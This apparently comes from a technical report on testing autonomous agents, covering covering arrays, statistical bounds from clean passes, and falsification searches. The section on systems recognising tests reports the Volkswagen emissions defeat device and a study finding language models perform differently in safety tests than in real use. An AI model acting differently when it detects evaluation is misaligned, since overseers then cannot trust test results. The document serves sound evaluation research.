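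Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, provide some direct evidence from models that answer questions about photographs. They degraded each photograph in one of five ways, such as blurring, and altered the text of the question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, and they ran all 400 combinations of a photograph change and a text change for each question. Two models from the Qwen family answered between 26% and 29% of the questions they had gotten right under each change on its own incorrectly under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6% of the combined runs failed.

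Wan and Wang used their full results to check how many of the vulnerable questions a smaller suite would have found. Covering arrays of 25 runs, which included every pair of values from any two of the four factors (each kind of change and its strength), found 53% to 57%. Running the strongest changes first found 65% to 68% in the same number of runs. An order learned from other models' failures found about 80%.

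Milder tests found failures that the most severe tests missed. Of the questions that models answered correctly under all 25 combinations at full strength, 11% to 14% were answered incorrectly at some lower strength. One model correctly answered "Black" to a question under every maximum-strength combination, but answered "Brown" when a slight blur was combined with a few altered characters. This happened partly because a stronger text change could alter different letters instead of adding to the weaker change. These models gave one answer per run rather than acting over time, but a longer sequence of decisions seems unlikely to make failures simpler.

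The number of factors in a failure also depends on how the tester defines them. In the automatic transmission example described earlier, each of the ten pedal numbers is restricted to its lowest or highest value. To exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds, the car needs full throttle at the first four moments and no brake at the first two. This failure involves at least six factors, so a 13-run array of strength three may well miss it. If the tester uses one throttle level and one brake level for the whole drive, the same failure involves two factors and any pairwise array includes it. But this simpler description leaves out every drive in which a pedal level changes, so it can only be one part of a suite.

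### Suites that people pick by hand

Most testers choose situations without an array. According to the NIST guide, experts typically write scenarios of use, choose input values for each, and perhaps add some unusual or suspect cases. Two older techniques make this somewhat more systematic. In equivalence partitioning, the tester groups situations that the agent should treat alike and runs at least one from each group. In boundary value analysis, the tester picks values on either side of a threshold, such as 9.9 and 10.1 metres for a rule that applies when a pedestrian is within 10 metres.

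A suite built from a list of categories includes at least one test for each. A pass applies to the rest of its category only if the agent treats all the situations in that category alike, which the tester usually can't check without more runs. The strength of the approach is that the people choosing the categories can use knowledge of the world that isn't in any array.

People are less good at covering combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) gathers measurements of suites that engineers had designed by conventional methods.

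| Suite | Pairs | Triples | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94% | 83% | 67% | 54% |
| Aircraft system | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Train control | 83% | 55% | 32% | 18% |
| Data analytics, best of six | 65% | 39% | | |
| Data analytics, lowest of six | 12% | 1% | | |

The spacecraft suite covered pairs thoroughly but omitted almost half of the five-way combinations. NIST's evidence suggests that few failures would need all five factors, so that gap may matter little. The train suite is more worrying because it omitted 17% of the pairs.

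Such percentages need a definition, because there is more than one correct way to measure pairwise coverage. In an example from the NIST guide, four runs of a system with four on/off factors contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. But only two of the six pairs of factors, or 33%, have all four of their combinations in the suite. Either calculation also identifies the missing combinations, so testers can keep the experts' scenarios and add a few runs to cover them.

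### Spreading runs over a continuous range

When factors are continuous, a tester can spread the runs across each factor's range instead of using fixed levels. In a Latin hypercube with n runs, the tester divides each range into n equal slices, places exactly one run in each slice, and matches the slices of different factors at random. With ten runs of the transmission, one run has its first throttle setting between 0 and 10, another between 10 and 20, and so on, and every other pedal setting is spread the same way.

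A Latin hypercube works very well for a failure that depends on a single factor. If the car fails whenever one throttle setting is in the top tenth of its range, a ten-run Latin hypercube is certain to include a failure, while ten independent random runs do so 65% of the time. The advantage almost disappears with two factors. If two settings must both be in their top tenth, the chance of including a failure is 10% for the Latin hypercube and 9.6% for random runs. In the terms used for arrays, a Latin hypercube has strength one.

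The runs of a Latin hypercube can even all fall along a diagonal, so that all factors rise together and most of the space is empty. Testers therefore often generate many hypercubes and keep the one whose two closest runs are farthest apart. Other space-filling designs minimize the largest distance from any point in the space to its nearest run.

The largest gap matters because it can support a proof. Suppose runs are deterministic, so each situation x has one robustness score ρ(x), and suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of distance:

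|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y).

Let h be the largest gap. Any untested situation x has a tested situation xᵢ within distance h, so

ρ(x) ≥ ρ(xᵢ) − L · h.

If every tested situation scores above L · h, then ρ(x) is above zero everywhere and no violation exists. A tester who recorded only pass or fail could not reach this conclusion. L also lets the tester calculate how far a pedal must move to use up a margin, which Fainekos and Pappas's result about nearby traces left open.

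The difficulty is that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of factors. If every factor is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one factor, then testing each factor at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 puts every situation within 0.1 of a tested one. This takes 25 runs with two factors, 3,125 with five, and 9,765,625 with ten. No other arrangement can do it with fewer runs, because each run covers a box with sides of 0.2, and it takes at least 5ᵈ such boxes to fill a space with d factors. If the tester uses straight-line distance instead, the largest distance to a tested situation on the same grid is 0.14 with two factors and 0.32 with ten, so the tested scores would also have to be higher.

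The transmission has ten factors. A run in which the driver holds the brake and the car never moves scores 120, and the flat-out run scores −0.2. The distance between any two profiles is at most 1, so L must be at least 120. Even after 9.8 million runs, the tester could rule out a violation only if every tested run scored above 12, meaning the car never exceeded 108. A better car, with a true top speed of 110 in the first 20 seconds, could fail this test even though it would always meet the requirement.

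Testers also rarely know L. They can estimate it from the steepest change in score between two runs, but the score may change more steeply where they haven't tested. For some requirements, no finite L exists. For example, if a formula includes the gear, a tiny change in the throttle can make the gearbox shift earlier and the score jump.

A tester can still use the inequality to see where another run would be most useful. A run that scores ρ rules out failures within a distance of ρ/L, so the lower the score, the smaller the area it clears. Runs should therefore be closer together where scores are low, and the tester needs some results first to know where that is.

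### Checking a cheaper method against a full grid

The J-turn study allows a direct comparison between a full grid and a method that uses results along the way. Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied six factors, with 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 3 levels, and ran all 1,152 combinations in the driving simulator CARLA. They counted a run as a success if the car turned to within 10 degrees of a full reversal and had stopped spinning and sliding during the last half second of the manoeuvre. The controller succeeded in 195 runs (16.9%), whereas its developers had reported a success rate of 90.11% under its training conditions.

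The grid showed interactions that testing one factor at a time would have missed. When the car began its turn at 10 metres per second, each of the three counter-steering angles worked in 37.5% to 56.2% of runs. At 6 metres per second, only the earliest angle worked. A tester who tried only one combination of speed and angle could have reported a success rate anywhere from 0% to 56.2%.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues then used the stored results to simulate a method that needs fewer runs. It started with the 128 corners of the grid, which combine the lowest and highest levels of the five ordered factors with each kind of weather. Wherever two runs along an edge had different outcomes, it tested the point halfway between them, and it repeated this until it had located the boundary, which took 60 runs. It used another 32 runs to probe the interior. Finally, it used 411 more to test the neighbours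 of every accepted run until it had enclosed the regions where the controller worked.

The method used 631 runs, or 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted runs. A random selection of the same size would have found about 107 on average. The method missed 14 accepted runs, all in two small, isolated regions at higher speeds. It had sampled 68 points there and all had failed, so it had no accepted run whose neighbours it could explore.

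The controller in this study failed almost everywhere, so the isolated regions were safe. For an agent that usually works, the isolated regions are more likely to be failures, and a method that starts from the corners would have the same trouble finding them. Chandra Shekar and colleagues recommend more probes in the interior when such regions matter.

The method also received the maximum score on a common measure of coverage, because it had tested every level of every factor. On a second measure, the share of the boundary between success and failure that had been tested, it scored 92.8%, which showed that something was missing. But calculating that figure requires the full grid, so a tester who had skipped the other 521 runs would not have known it.

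### Whether covering situations covers behaviour

All these designs spread runs over situations, but the tester wants to know what the agent does. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and argue that this difference is serious for agents built on language models. Established methods require the range of possible behaviour to be limited, so that a sample can represent the whole. But an agent built on a language model chooses which sources to consult and which tools to use as it runs. Each step becomes the input to the next, and the agent may retain information from earlier sessions.

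Some of this comes from an incomplete list of factors. If an agent is deterministic and the tester has set everything that affects it, the situation fully determines the behaviour. The agent's memory can be a factor, with an empty memory as one level and a long history as another. Tools are harder to handle this way, because levels chosen in advance can't cover requests that nobody foresaw. An agent may ask for a file or a web page that the tester never prepared, and the tester then has to decide how the environment responds.

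A practical remedy is to measure behaviour separately, after the runs. NIST distinguishes the combinations in a suite, which a tester can count before running anything, from branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the runs executed. If a covering array leaves many branches unexecuted, NIST advises changing the input values or using a stronger array. For instance, if the only pressures tested are 20 and 50, no array will reach the code for pressures below 10.

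The same check works with an agent's traces. A tester can list the tools the agent called, the modes it entered and the requirements whose triggers occurred, then look for what is missing and add situations to cover it. The missing gear changes that Dokhanchi and colleagues found were a gap of this kind.

Researchers testing neural networks have tried counting which neurons activate, as a substitute for counting branches. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, warns that covering combinations of neurons can take a lot of computation in large models. Wan and Wang cite an evaluation in which test suites with higher neuron coverage did not reliably find more defects, and they judged their own suites by the failures they exposed. Tool calls and triggers are a better guide because they relate directly to the requirement, though a tester can count only the behaviours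 that somebody thought to look for.

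## What a clean pass shows, and how reuse weakens it

If an agent passes every test, what the tester can conclude depends on how the tester chose the test situations. The arithmetic is simplest when the tester drew them at random from the conditions in which the agent is used.

### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's failure rate. One run in a randomly drawn situation passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all pass with probability

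(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs therefore gets through 100 runs without a failure about 90% of the time.

| Failure rate | No failure in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In 10,000 runs | Runs needed to cut the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 299 |
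| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 29,956 |

The numbers in the last column are all close to 3 divided by the failure rate p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. Conversely, if n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is very accurate for long suites but gives a slightly high bound for short ones. After ten clean runs, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

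The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 3/n, a clean pass of n runs would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n. With one failure in the n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

A clean pass can be compatible with a failure rate much worse than the one the tester hopes to beat. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate, but the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. At the old agent's rate, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes the new agent from the old one.

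Outside knowledge can tighten the bound. Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the doctor can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. An earlier version's record could tighten the bound for a driving controller in the same way, but the conclusion would then depend on the new version resembling the old one, which is doubtful after retraining. Even among starting beliefs that are supposed to be neutral, the analyst's choice can put the 95% limit after ten clean trials anywhere from almost zero to 23.8%.

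An upper bound that is cautious in one calculation can also be incautious in another. One of the three authors had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives in the same screening programme. The rule of three's upper bound on the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the authors' best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. Testers can make the same mistake with an automatic checker that flags failures, if they use the upper bound on its false-alarm rate to decide how many flagged runs deserve attention.

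### The scale for road deaths

The number of runs needed becomes impractical when the failures that matter are very rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile counts as a run, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

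The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass that test half the time.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record rules out only death rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, some 210 times the human rate. Even this bound is generous, because a trained operator was almost always at the wheel, ready to take over. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate below the human one.

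Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. To estimate a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, a tester needs to see about 96 failures, however rare they are. At the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take even longer to measure. Developers would change the software many times in those years, and after each change somebody would have to decide whether the earlier miles still counted.

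### Why the draw has to be random

The calculation assumes that every run has the same probability p of failing, and that p is the agent's failure rate in actual use. Both assumptions hold if the tester draws each situation independently from the distribution of situations the agent meets in use. Testers break this condition more often than any other, usually by writing the situations themselves.

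Suppose a car never brakes in time for pedestrians on wet roads at night, and that these conditions make up 2% of its encounters with pedestrians. A tester writes 5,000 situations, all in daylight or on dry roads, and the car passes every one. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.06%, but the true rate is 2%. Adding another 50,000 situations of the same kind would lower the supposed bound to about 0.005% without changing the car.

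A hand-picked suite may also be harder than ordinary use, so the supposed bound can be too high or too low. A covering array gives no bound either, because it controls which combinations appear in the suite, not how often they occur in use.

The draws don't have to match ordinary use exactly if the tester corrects for the known difference, a method called importance sampling. A random draw from whatever distribution happened to be available isn't enough. If a company samples from last year's journeys in a sunny city, the bound applies only to last year's journeys in that city.

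### Repeating a situation and drawing a new one

Repeated runs of one situation have a lot in common, so counting them as separate tests can make a small suite look much larger than it is. An agent might always fail in 5% of situations and never fail in the rest. If a tester draws 10 situations at random and runs the agent 1,000 times in each, the 10,000 runs will miss every failure with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, the same as if the agent had run once in each. With 10,000 separately drawn situations, the tester would be practically certain to see a failure.

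The general case depends on how much the probability of failure, f*(x), varies from one situation to another. Let B be the variance of f*(x) between situations, and let W be the average variance within a situation, which is the mean of f*(x) · (1 − f*(x)). If a tester draws m situations and runs each k times, the variance of the measured failure rate is

B/m + W/(mk).

More repeats reduce only the second term. Let r be the share of the total variance that lies between situations, B/(B + W). Then mk runs are worth as much as

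mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent runs. With 10 situations and 1,000 repeats, the 10,000 runs are worth 10,000 if r is 0, about 66 if r is 0.15 and only 10 if r is 1. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate r from the results. The safe course is to count the situations and ignore the repeats, which puts the upper bound for this suite at 26%.

For a fixed number of runs, running each of many new situations once gives the most accurate average. But new situations often cost more than repeats, especially when each one needs its own simulated office or set of files. If a new situation costs c times as much as a run, running each situation about √(c · W/B) times gives the most accurate estimate for a given budget. With c = 20, that is 10 or 11 runs per situation when r = 0.15, and 4 or 5 when r = 0.5. Repeats also show whether a failure is consistent or intermittent, which helps a developer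 find its cause.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of variation in language models. Its test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The paper calculated how often a model would answer correctly on one try, on all four tries at a question, and on all sixteen tries at a family, four per question. The last column in the table below shows what the sixteen-try score would have been if every try had been independent, with the model's single-try accuracy as the chance of success.

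| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |

The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question four times lowered its score by only 0.3 percentage points, because it nearly always failed the same questions. Adding the three reworded variants lowered it by another 5.1 points. A tester looking for that model's failures would have learned far more from rewording the questions than from repeating them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions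 that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions that it answered correctly only some of the time.

The variants within a family behaved almost like unrelated questions. Among the twelve most consistent models, the correlation between results within a family was 0.09 to 0.20, so the 544 questions provide about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three variants drew 11 wrong answers in total. A suite that contained only one of those three would have shown almost no failures in this family.

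These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question in the exam only if at least one model on a panel had failed it. The exam also tests single answers. An agent that has to read twenty screens correctly to finish a task has more chances to make a mistake, though it may also have more chances to notice one.

### A bound from learning theory

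The rule of three deals with one unknown, the failure rate. Learning theory extends the same calculation to many claims at once. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues used it in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) to work out when a tester can stop running random tests because more are unlikely to reach new code.

Imagine a long list of possible rules about a program, from which the tester strikes out any rule that a test contradicts. A rule that is wrong for more than a share ε of the inputs survives m random tests with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If the list contains |H| rules, the probability that any rule this bad survives is less than |H| · e^(−εm). To keep it below δ, the tester needs

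m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For a single rule and δ = 0.05, this is 3/ε, the rule of three again.

In Walkinshaw and colleagues' setting, a rule gives each of the program's n blocks of code one of three labels: executed by every test, executed by no test, or unspecified. That gives 3ⁿ possible rules, so ln |H| is n · ln 3 and the number of tests needed grows linearly with the number of blocks. Their example, a small program that classifies triangles, has 16 blocks and needs 199 tests when ε and δ are both 0.1. After three tests, the only false claim left was that no input reaches the line for equilateral triangles. Test 112, which happened to have three equal sides, corrected it.

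That was slightly lucky, and the bound doesn't guarantee it. With sides drawn from the whole numbers 1 to 10, one triangle in 100 is equilateral. With sides up to 100, it would be one in 10,000, and 199 tests would almost certainly include no equilateral triangles. The bound would still be 199, because a claim wrong on one input in 10,000 is well within the permitted error of 10%.

The researchers also tried the bound on a driving agent in the simulator CARLA. They compared the code reached by the full set of 2,400 runs with the code reached by random subsets of the size the formula gave. Coverage was the same for 31 of 32 source files and differed by one percentage point for the other. In a separate experiment on about 7,000 Java programs, doubling the number of tests increased coverage by more than 10 percentage points in only 0.3% of cases. The researchers suspect that those programs contain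 large sections that run only under very unusual conditions.

This bound can't replace 3/n, because a test can reach a line of code without revealing whether the agent fails there. The bound is even less informative for a learned agent, because much of the agent's behaviour depends on numerical weights, and a neural network may execute the same lines whether the car brakes or accelerates. The formula also requires independent draws from a distribution that stays fixed throughout the test. Falsification breaks that condition, so a tester can't use the formula to decide when to stop searching.

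### Tuning to the suite

Developers rarely test only once. Suppose five successive versions of an agent each fail in 1% of situations, and the developers test each version in 300 freshly drawn situations. Each version has about a 5% chance of a clean pass, so the chance that at least one of the five passes is about 22%. If the developers release the first version that passes and report only that test, their claim of a failure rate below 1% will be much less justified than it seems.

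The formula for many rules also applies to many versions. To trust every clean pass among K versions, a tester needs (ln K + ln(1/δ))/ε runs for each version. For 20 versions, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 6,000 runs per version, compared with 3,000 for a single version. The tester can use the same 6,000 situations for every version if the developers finished all the versions before seeing any results.

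Reuse weakens a clean pass more when developers use the results to write the next version. If they hear only that a version failed somewhere, and stop at the first clean pass, K is still the number of attempts. If they see which situations failed, they can write a fix for each one, and K has to include every version they might have written in response to any pattern of passes and failures. A suite of m situations has 2ᵐ such patterns, so ln K can be as large as 0.69m. A clean pass then can't guarantee a failure rate below 69%, however long the suite is. In this worst case, the agent stores the right response to every situation in the suite. Most fixes also help in other situations, but a clean pass on the same suite doesn't measure how much.

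Developers are still right to fix the failures, but any later claim about the failure rate must be based on newly drawn test cases that they haven't seen.

With language models, the tuning can happen without anyone intending it. If a test's questions and answers are on the web, they may be in a model's training data. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Their results also show some effects of familiarity. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise, instead of reading the detail that had changed. In one case, it gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle whose key condition the researchers had altered. The same answer would have passed in a suite that used the original riddle.

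### When the system recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a system that behaved differently under test. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published speed profile. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported on three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, that they had also driven on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Both Volkswagens had met the limit for nitrogen oxides on the rollers, but they emitted between 5 and 35 times that limit on the road.

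In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect emissions tests, and ran the full emission controls only during them. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The car would have passed a thousand repeats of the official test, and a thousand tests with new speed profiles if its software could still detect that it was on rollers. The failure rate was close to zero in the laboratory and close to one on the road, and no number of laboratory runs could have revealed the difference.

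The case led computer scientists to look for such cheating with falsification. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Software doping analysis for human oversight*, start from the idea that a small change in driving should cause only a small change in emissions. The tester first records the emissions from the official speed profile. Any other drive that stays within a set distance of that profile must then produce emissions within a set distance of the recorded ones. This requirement compares two drives, but because the official one is already recorded, the tester can write it in signal temporal logic as a condition on the other drive alone. The margin by which a drive meets this condition can then guide a search for one that looks almost like the official test but pollutes far more.

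This works if the search can vary what the software uses to recognise the test. A search over speed profiles on rollers could expose software that checks for the official profile. But it might never expose software that checks whether the steering wheel moves, because the steering wheel stays still in every run on rollers.

Language models can also notice that they are being tested, without being programmed to. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, the reverse of the Volkswagen pattern. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, accurately or not, changed the results substantially. Testers therefore can't assume that recognizing a test always improves an agent's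 results.

Agents can still recognize a test when testers search for new situations. OpenAI cites synthetic data as one thing that can make a test obvious, and a search may produce stranger material than a person would write, because it keeps whatever changes the score. An inbox may look staged if every message pushes the agent towards the same forbidden action, even when each message is believable by itself. If the agent refuses, the tester can't tell whether it would have refused the same request in an ordinary inbox.

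## Running a search for violations, and how it misses them

A search doesn't need a list of situations. It needs ranges to search within, a score for each run, and a rule for choosing the next situation. Tools differ mainly in that rule, and the rest of the procedure is much the same everywhere:

1. Set the range of every factor, such as the throttle and the brake of the automatic transmission.
2. Reduce each input that varies over time to a few control points, and decide how to fill in the values between them.
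3. Run the agent in a first situation, or in a first batch spread over the ranges.
4. Compute the robustness of each trace.
5. Use the scores so far to propose another situation, and run it.
6. Stop when a score is negative or the budget is spent.
7. Replay any counterexample on an independent checker.

The last step, checking the reported violation, is easy to skip, but it catches real mistakes. In the yearly competition for falsification tools, Khandait and colleagues check that each submitted input lies within the permitted ranges and breaks the requirement, and that the reported score agrees with the verdict. In 2026 their checker rejected some counterexamples for an engine model because the throttle was at exactly 61.2 degrees, when the rules required a lower value. The searches had used values just below 61.2, but exporting them to a file had rounded them up.

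### Choosing the next situation

Simulated annealing stores little more than the current situation. It takes a random step from that situation and runs the new one. If the score falls, the search moves to the new situation. If the score rises by Δ, the search still moves with probability e^(−βΔ), which lets it leave a local minimum that contains no violation. It accepts a rise of 2 about 37% of the time when β is 0.5, and about 2% of the time when β is 2. The tool adjusts β during the search.

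Annealing assumes little about the score, so it suits runs that can be repeated thousands of times, but how it takes each step matters a great deal. In *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues gave the transmission model an extra input with 210 control points that was connected to nothing. The usual step moved all the inputs along one random direction and stopped when any input reached its limit, so the useless input kept the throttle from moving far. With this rule, 51 of 100 searches found a violation of the easiest requirement, compared with 99 when each input could move separately. For a harder requirement, letting the inputs move separately raised the number from 1 to 54.

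The cross-entropy method draws a batch of situations from a probability distribution, keeps the lowest-scoring tenth or so, refits the distribution to those, and draws the next batch from it. Evolution strategies work similarly. CMA-ES, the one falsification tools use most, draws from a normal distribution and updates both its centre and its covariance, which records how inputs should change together. For example, if a hard throttle lowers the score only when the brake is off, later batches will tend to combine the two. Both methods suit testers who can run many simulations in parallel, but they can settle on one area too early. Genetic algorithms mix and mutate the best situations found so far. Elimelech and colleagues point out that these algorithms can handle discrete choices, such as the type of vehicle ahead, while most other optimisers assume that every factor has a continuous range.

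When a single run takes hours, searching a faster approximation of the system, called a surrogate, can save time. ARIsTEO, one of the competition's tools, fits a simple model to a few real runs, searches the model for an input that causes a violation, and tries that input on the real system. If the real system passes, the tool adds that run to its data, refits the model and searches again. Another tool, FlexiFal, fits a decision tree that predicts robustness. Each branch of the tree ends in a set of input ranges, such as a first throttle setting above 80 and a brake below 10, and the tool concentrates its runs on the ranges with the lowest predicted robustness. In both cases, a violation in the surrogate counts only once the real system reproduces it.

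Automata learning builds a model of the system's behaviour instead of its score. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) describes FalCAuN, a tool that reduces inputs and outputs to a few symbols. It then learns a Mealy machine from past runs, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the output and next state for each input. A model checker examines every path through the machine. If it finds a violation, FalCAuN replays the input on the real system and uses any disagreement to correct the machine. If it finds none, FalCAuN looks for inputs on which the machine and the system behave differently, first trying those that bring the system close to a violation.

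The learned machine doesn't depend on the requirement, so a tester with ten requirements can reuse it for all of them instead of starting each search from scratch. But it represents the system only coarsely. For the competition's transmission model, FalCAuN allowed three throttle values and two brake values.

None of these methods uses the meaning of signal names such as "throttle". A language model can, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues include the signal names in its prompt, along with earlier inputs, their scores and the output values at the critical moment. Their tool needs no starting batch and proposes one situation at a time. For six of 21 benchmark requirements, it typically found a violation on the first run, before a numerical optimiser would have had any information to work from. The method should help less when the signal names are uninformative. The benchmarks have also been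 public for years, so the results may partly reflect the model having seen them in training. GLLMPro, a similar tool in the competition, discards proposals that are out of range or repeat earlier ones before running them.

### Bayesian optimisation, run by run

Bayesian optimisation suits expensive runs and situations with few factors. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far. For every untested situation, this statistical model gives a predicted score m and a standard deviation s, which is larger far from any tested situation. The search then runs the situation with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its score would undercut the lowest score so far, f*, counting zero when it doesn't:

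EI = (f* − m) · Φ(z) + s · φ(z), where z = (f* − m)/s.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and the density of the standard normal distribution. A situation can have a high expected improvement because its predicted score is low or because the prediction is uncertain.

In an invented example with one factor, a car drives past a row of parked vans and a pedestrian steps out at some moment in the first 10 seconds. The tester sets that moment in half-second steps. The score is the margin, in metres, by which the car keeps its required distance. The tester assumes that scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and that the correlation between the scores for two moments d seconds apart is e^(−d²/4), which is 0.78 for moments one second apart and 0.02 for moments four seconds apart. Real tools usually estimate these figures from the runs. The search starts with runs at three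 evenly spaced moments.

| Run | Pedestrian steps out at | Predicted score | Expected improvement | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | | | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5 s | | | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9 s | | | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 2.4 ± 1.6 | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 s | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 3 s | 3.3 ± 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3.5 s | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 0.07 | −0.2 |

After three runs, the lowest score is 2. At 6.5 seconds the model predicts 2.42 with a standard deviation of 1.59, so z is −0.27 and the expected improvement is −0.167 + 0.614, or about 0.45. At 5.5 seconds it predicts a lower score, 2.05, but with a much smaller standard deviation, so the expected improvement is only 0.25.

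Run 4 lowers the best score to 1.4, so the search tries another moment nearby. Run 5 scores about as predicted, and the highest expected improvement left in this area is now only 0.06, at 6 seconds. The predicted score at 3 seconds is 3.3, well above the best so far, but the nearest runs are 2 seconds away and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the expected improvement is higher there. The search tries 3 seconds in run 6, which scores far below the prediction, and run 7 breaks the requirement. A search that only moved downhill from its best run would have stayed near 6.5 seconds.

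The model's assumptions can also hide a failure. This model assumes that the score changes smoothly over a second or two, so its predictions would carry little uncertainty for moments right next to a passing run, even if the car failed in one of them. Elimelech and colleagues warn that testers often choose such assumptions because they make the computation easier, and that performance can drop sharply when a requirement has several parts. With many factors, almost every situation is far from every tested one, and the predictions are of little use until the search has made many runs.

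### Adversaries that act during the run

The methods described so far fix the whole input before the run begins. A reinforcement-learning adversary instead chooses its moves during the run, in response to what the agent does, and learns over many runs which moves lead to a failure. This approach suits situations with other road users, because their behaviour depends on the agent's.

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) trained an adversary car to cause a crash among the vehicles behind it without crashing itself. The car controlled its own steering and acceleration, using simulated laser-scanner readings. In a single-lane column of cars, the learned adversary found an average of 104 counterexamples in 1,000 samples, while the cross-entropy method found 528. On a multi-lane highway, the learned adversary found more, 155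 to 118. But its runs took 7.2 seconds each, compared with 2.2 for the cross-entropy method, so the cross-entropy method still found about two and a half times as many counterexamples per second of computing.

A final score doesn't show a learner which of several hundred moves mattered. CRLFal, a tool that entered the competition in 2026, therefore rewards each step according to how much it contributed to the violation.

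Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. At each step, the adversary chooses small disturbances, such as sensor errors or changes in a pedestrian's pace, and a model of the environment assigns each one a probability. The adversary's reward at each step is the logarithm of that probability. A run that ends without a failure brings a large penalty, which usually grows with the agent's distance from failing. Because the sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the probabilities' product, the adversary gets the highest total reward by finding the most probable path to a failure. The search can use either tree search or reinforcement learning.

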